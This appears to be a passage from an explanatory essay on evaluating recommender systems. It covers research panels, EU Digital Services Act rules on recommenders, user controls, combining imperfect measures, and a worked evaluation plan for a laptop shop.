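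All of these methods need to be checked against how people fare later. University researchers can rarely do this, because companies control the services and the data. POPROX, a news platform built by university researchers, tries to address this problem. Since January 2025, it has sent personalized newsletters of Associated Press articles to subscribers who have agreed to take part in research. Other researchers can test their own recommenders on these subscribers and survey them, without recruiting people for each study.

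*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built a platform for recommending news in newsletters. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and can change their ratings at any time. The team found these ratings surprisingly hard to use, because they found no published research on news recommendation that used such declared interests and their ranking model had no obvious place for them. They also found that few standard accuracy measures show whether recommendations match what people asked for, so they still judge this largely by reading the newsletters. They don't report whether any recommender left readers better informed.

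A panel can reveal delayed effects, as Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of flattering AI did, but panels lose members. If half of a group rates a newsletter 6 out of 7 and the other half rates it 4, the average is 5. If half of the unhappy readers then leave, the average rises to 5.3 although nobody is happier. Researchers therefore need to keep surveying people who cancel.

Panels also need many members. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A study would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. Volunteers for a research newsletter may also differ from people who scroll through a commercial feed.

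### User controls and the law

Another approach is to let people choose how a service ranks items for them. Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, including which matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, people must be able to switch between them easily at any time. According to the law firm Freshfields, platforms don't have to list every parameter or disclose their weights. X therefore seems to have disclosed more than Article 27 requires when it published the weight it gives a reply.

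Article 38 adds a duty for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This version doesn't have to be the default or meet a quality standard. A list of the most popular items could qualify, even though it might strengthen the feedback loop that favors items that became popular early.

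The European Commission's main recent cases against recommender systems concern harmful design. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok in February over features such as infinite scrolling. TikTok called the finding "categorically false". In July, the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists the features in question as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations.

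In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk that its "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said the system treats repeated viewing of videos about weight loss or body image as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. TikTok disputes this finding too. It could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The case rests on the Act's duties to assess and reduce risks, not on Articles 27 and 38.

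Few people use the controls they already have. On most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users changed anything apart from whom they followed. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had turned off the algorithmic feed. These figures predate the duties on very large platforms, so they don't show how many people use the options that Article 38 requires.

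Low use of an optional setting doesn't prove that people are happy with the default. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If the two groups were alike, about 34% of people would have kept whichever setting they were given. But 65% of those whose counts were hidden by default turned them back on, which shows that many people will change a setting if they care about it and can find it.

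People might find it easier to describe what they want in ordinary words than to adjust settings. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, propose recommenders built on language models that would keep a written profile the user could read and correct. Such a recommender could run outside the platforms and search many sites. But users would have to write down their aims, and people who don't press a button may not do that either. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that web pages could also contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model.

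### Whose idea of the good?

A skeptic could object that all of these alternatives replace one proxy with another, since people can tap "Satisfied" without being satisfied, or return without having gotten any value. Some of the alternatives may also impose someone else's idea of a good life, because raters decide what counts as trashy and researchers decide what an hour of a traveler's time is worth, whereas ranking by engagement at least responds to what people do.

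This objection is partly right, but engagement isn't neutral either. A company that ranks by watch time has also decided what counts, without giving users a say. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking people which of their own preferences they endorse. Someone may enjoy celebrity gossip and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. A recommender with this information could help people develop the preferences they want to have, without a rater or researcher choosing for them. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also push people to change these deeper preferences.

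A better reply to the objection is that imperfect measures can expose one another if their errors differ. Anwar and colleagues assume that temptation affects both choices and ratings, but that it affects ratings less because people reflect more when they rate something. Suppose enrichment makes up a quarter of the choice score and three quarters of the rating score, with temptation making up the rest. A cat video with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9 gets a choice score of 7.25 and a rating score of 3.75. Neither number is right, but together they reveal the enrichment:

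enrichment = (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2 = (11.25 − 7.25) / 2 = 2

This works only if the engineers know the weights. If temptation affected ratings as much as it affects choices, the two scores would always be equal, and the engineers would learn nothing by comparing them.

Measures often share errors in this way. If k measures have errors of the same typical size s, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

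s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging four measures halves the error if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the error by only 21%, and adding more measures could never reduce it by more than 29%. Schaffer and colleagues' four nearly identical attitude scores are an extreme case. Clicks, stars and return visits also share a source of error, because they all come from people who may never have seen laptop B. These measures can therefore agree and still all fail to reveal the same mistake.

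When measures disagree, someone still has to decide which one to trust. If satisfaction falls while quality scores rise, users may dislike good content, or the raters may judge quality poorly. A company should also keep some measures for evaluation only. If it trains the ranker on every measure it has, an improvement in any of them may only mean that the ranker has learned to raise that measure without making better recommendations.

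### A plan for the laptop shop

Suppose the shop stocks 200 laptops and wants to know whether a new recommender helps people choose better than the old one. It randomly assigns each shopper to one of the two recommenders for the whole trial. It logs every laptop it displays, the laptop's position, and the other laptops on the page.

**Random exposure.** In both groups, the shop fills one randomly chosen place on each page with a laptop picked at random from its stock. After 40,000 pages, each laptop has had about 200 random displays. If 5% of shoppers would click on a laptop, the click rate measured from these displays will usually be within about three percentage points of that figure. This is precise enough to find a neglected laptop that 12% of shoppers would click on, but not to rank laptops with similar appeal.

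**Dominance check.** Before the trial, the shop lists attributes on which nearly everyone agrees what is better, such as price, battery life, memory and warranty. For each sale, a program looks for a laptop in stock that dominated the one sold, meaning it was at least as good on every listed attribute and better on at least one. The program also records whether that laptop was on the page, so that the shop can tell poor displays from poor choices. If 10% of sales under the old recommender are of dominated laptops, the shop needs about 1,350 sales in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%. It should also report how many shoppers in each group bought nothing, because a recommender could reduce bad purchases by discouraging people from buying anything.

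A **baseline-adjusted survey** starts before shoppers see any recommendations, when a random sample of them say how satisfied they would be with five random laptops. Two weeks after delivery, buyers in the sample answer the same question about the laptop they bought, with no predicted rating on the screen. The shop compares the two groups, controlling for the baseline instead of subtracting it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 answers per group, or about 290 if the baseline and later answers have a correlation of 0.5. Since the early questions might make people think harder about their purchase, the shop should check whether shoppers who answered them bought different laptops from those who weren't asked.

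At the end of this survey, the shop shows a random sample of buyers the best alternatives that were in stock, including any that dominated their laptop, and offers them a free exchange. The shop has to make the offer early, because after six months almost anyone would swap a used laptop for a new one.

**Follow-up.** Six months after delivery, the shop asks all buyers, including those who returned their laptop, whether they still use it, what problems they have had and whether they would choose it again. It then offers a larger reward to a random sample of those who don't reply, to find out whether they are less happy than those who do.

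The shop should decide in advance what it will do if the measures disagree:

| Result for the new recommender | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher satisfaction, more dominated purchases | It is persuasive or pleasant but steers people badly | Don't launch it |
| Lower satisfaction, fewer dominated purchases | It takes more effort, or the list of attributes leaves something out | Ask buyers why before deciding |
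| Better early answers, worse answers after six months | It favors features that impress people at first | Give more weight to the later answers |
| No change in sales, but many clicks on random laptops | Both recommenders hide good options | Change how the shop selects candidates |

The shop would again record a sale and a five-star rating from the traveler who never saw B. The dominance check would flag the purchase the same day, because B was in stock but not on the page, and the exchange offer could then let the traveler switch. If they kept D, the shop should ask why, since they might care about something missing from the shop's list, such as the keyboard.
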